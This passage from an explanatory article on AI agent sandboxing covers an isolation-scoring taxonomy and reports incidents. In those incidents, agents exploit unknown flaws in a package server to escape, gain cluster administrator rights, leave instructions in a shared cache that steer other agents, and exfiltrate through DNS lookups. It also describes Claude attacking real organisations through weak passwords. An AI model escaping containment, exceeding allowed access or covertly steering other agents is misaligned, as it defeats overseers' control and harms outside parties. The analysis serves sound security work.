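| 0 | Nothing enforces the rule | Open network |
| 1 | The code can ignore the rule | An environment variable that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software enforces the rule, and an operator could reconfigure it | A proxy as the only exit |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and the process cannot undo it | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

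The taxonomy's initial release scored 26 products. E2B's sandboxes get 4 for isolation because they use Firecracker, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets from environment variables. Claude Code on a user's own machine gets 3 for isolation and 1 for credentials. A single grade for each product would not show these differences between layers.

The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The virtual machine in the sales example would score 4 for isolation but fail this rule, because its network is open and the key is readable. The taxonomy's author considers that combination the most common set-up and calls it "a false sense of security".

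Some of the taxonomy's scores are too generous. The top score is meant for cases where there is nothing to attack, but a virtual machine gets it too, even though code in the guest can attack the monitor and the host's virtualisation code. The taxonomy also recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer, which works only if the products cover the same traffic. A credential broker with a high score adds no protection if the user's real keys are still mounted in the virtual machine.

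According to TechRadar, nearly all the scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests, though the project includes a program for checking a running sandbox. The taxonomy also has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials. It scores whether a log exists and resists tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

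### Whether sandboxing is enough for very capable agents

The 2026 incidents led several security researchers to ask whether any sandbox can contain an agent that is good at breaking into computers. In September, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to assess the arguments. His main example is OpenAI's infrastructure for training and testing agents, where the only permitted way out was Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. By late May the agents had found a chain of previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. They later broke into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

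The case suggests that a capable agent can find new flaws in anything the boundary lets it reach. Trail of Bits came to the same view after a test with GPT 5.6-Cyber, and concluded in a post that Schneier quotes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough for such a model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, helped investigate the OpenAI incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants common standards for training models that have no motive to cheat on tests.

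Green also raises a problem that would remain even if every sandbox worked. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package cache, where they left instructions that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that personal agents could influence each other in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. An instruction that made each agent pass it on would then spread like a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, though Green knew of no case outside a laboratory.

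A builder can give each test agent its own cache, but an office assistant is of little use if it cannot exchange messages. The worm is therefore a stronger objection to relying on sandboxes alone than any single escape, because it can spread without a kernel or virtual machine failing.

Other commentators reply that many of the failures were configuration mistakes. In the TechRadar article, the chief executive of Coder calls the escape a red herring and claims that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable tools. He thinks the incident is surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

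Considerable evidence supports this reply. Green notes that when OpenAI rebuilt the crashed server in July, it left unpatched a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. In September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, a well-known way out of a sandbox. Willison reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the network open, so Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox. It got into the organisations by basic means such as weak passwords.

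Configuration does not explain everything. OpenAI had limited its agents to one exit, and they left through previously unknown flaws in it. A stricter builder could have replaced the live server with a fixed set of packages, but then the agents could not have fetched anything new. The claim about a properly configured sandbox is also hard to check. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment with the taxonomy, but found that OpenAI had described its isolation only as "highly isolated" and had published nothing on files or resource limits. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that he understands why a company would keep such details private, but that secrecy also means fewer people looking for faults.

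Few tests exist that might settle the matter. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, models tested on the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench exploited common misconfigurations but no kernel flaws. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) later added in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the benchmark's public version, which covers both kinds of weakness, so the gap has probably narrowed. By contrast, the security company CrowdStrike states in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its attack agents has escaped its seven layers of controls, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

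How much the dispute matters to a builder depends on what the agent's code has to reach. A script that holds one open file and one output pipe can attack only the kernel's code for those few operations, and a builder can run even that script in a virtual machine with no network. An agent that installs packages, reads mail and calls online services can attack all of those services, and it can do harm through them without finding any flaw. Even a correctly configured sandbox leaves much of that agent's risk in place, so the builder also has to depend on the model's behavior and on people who can stop the agent quickly.
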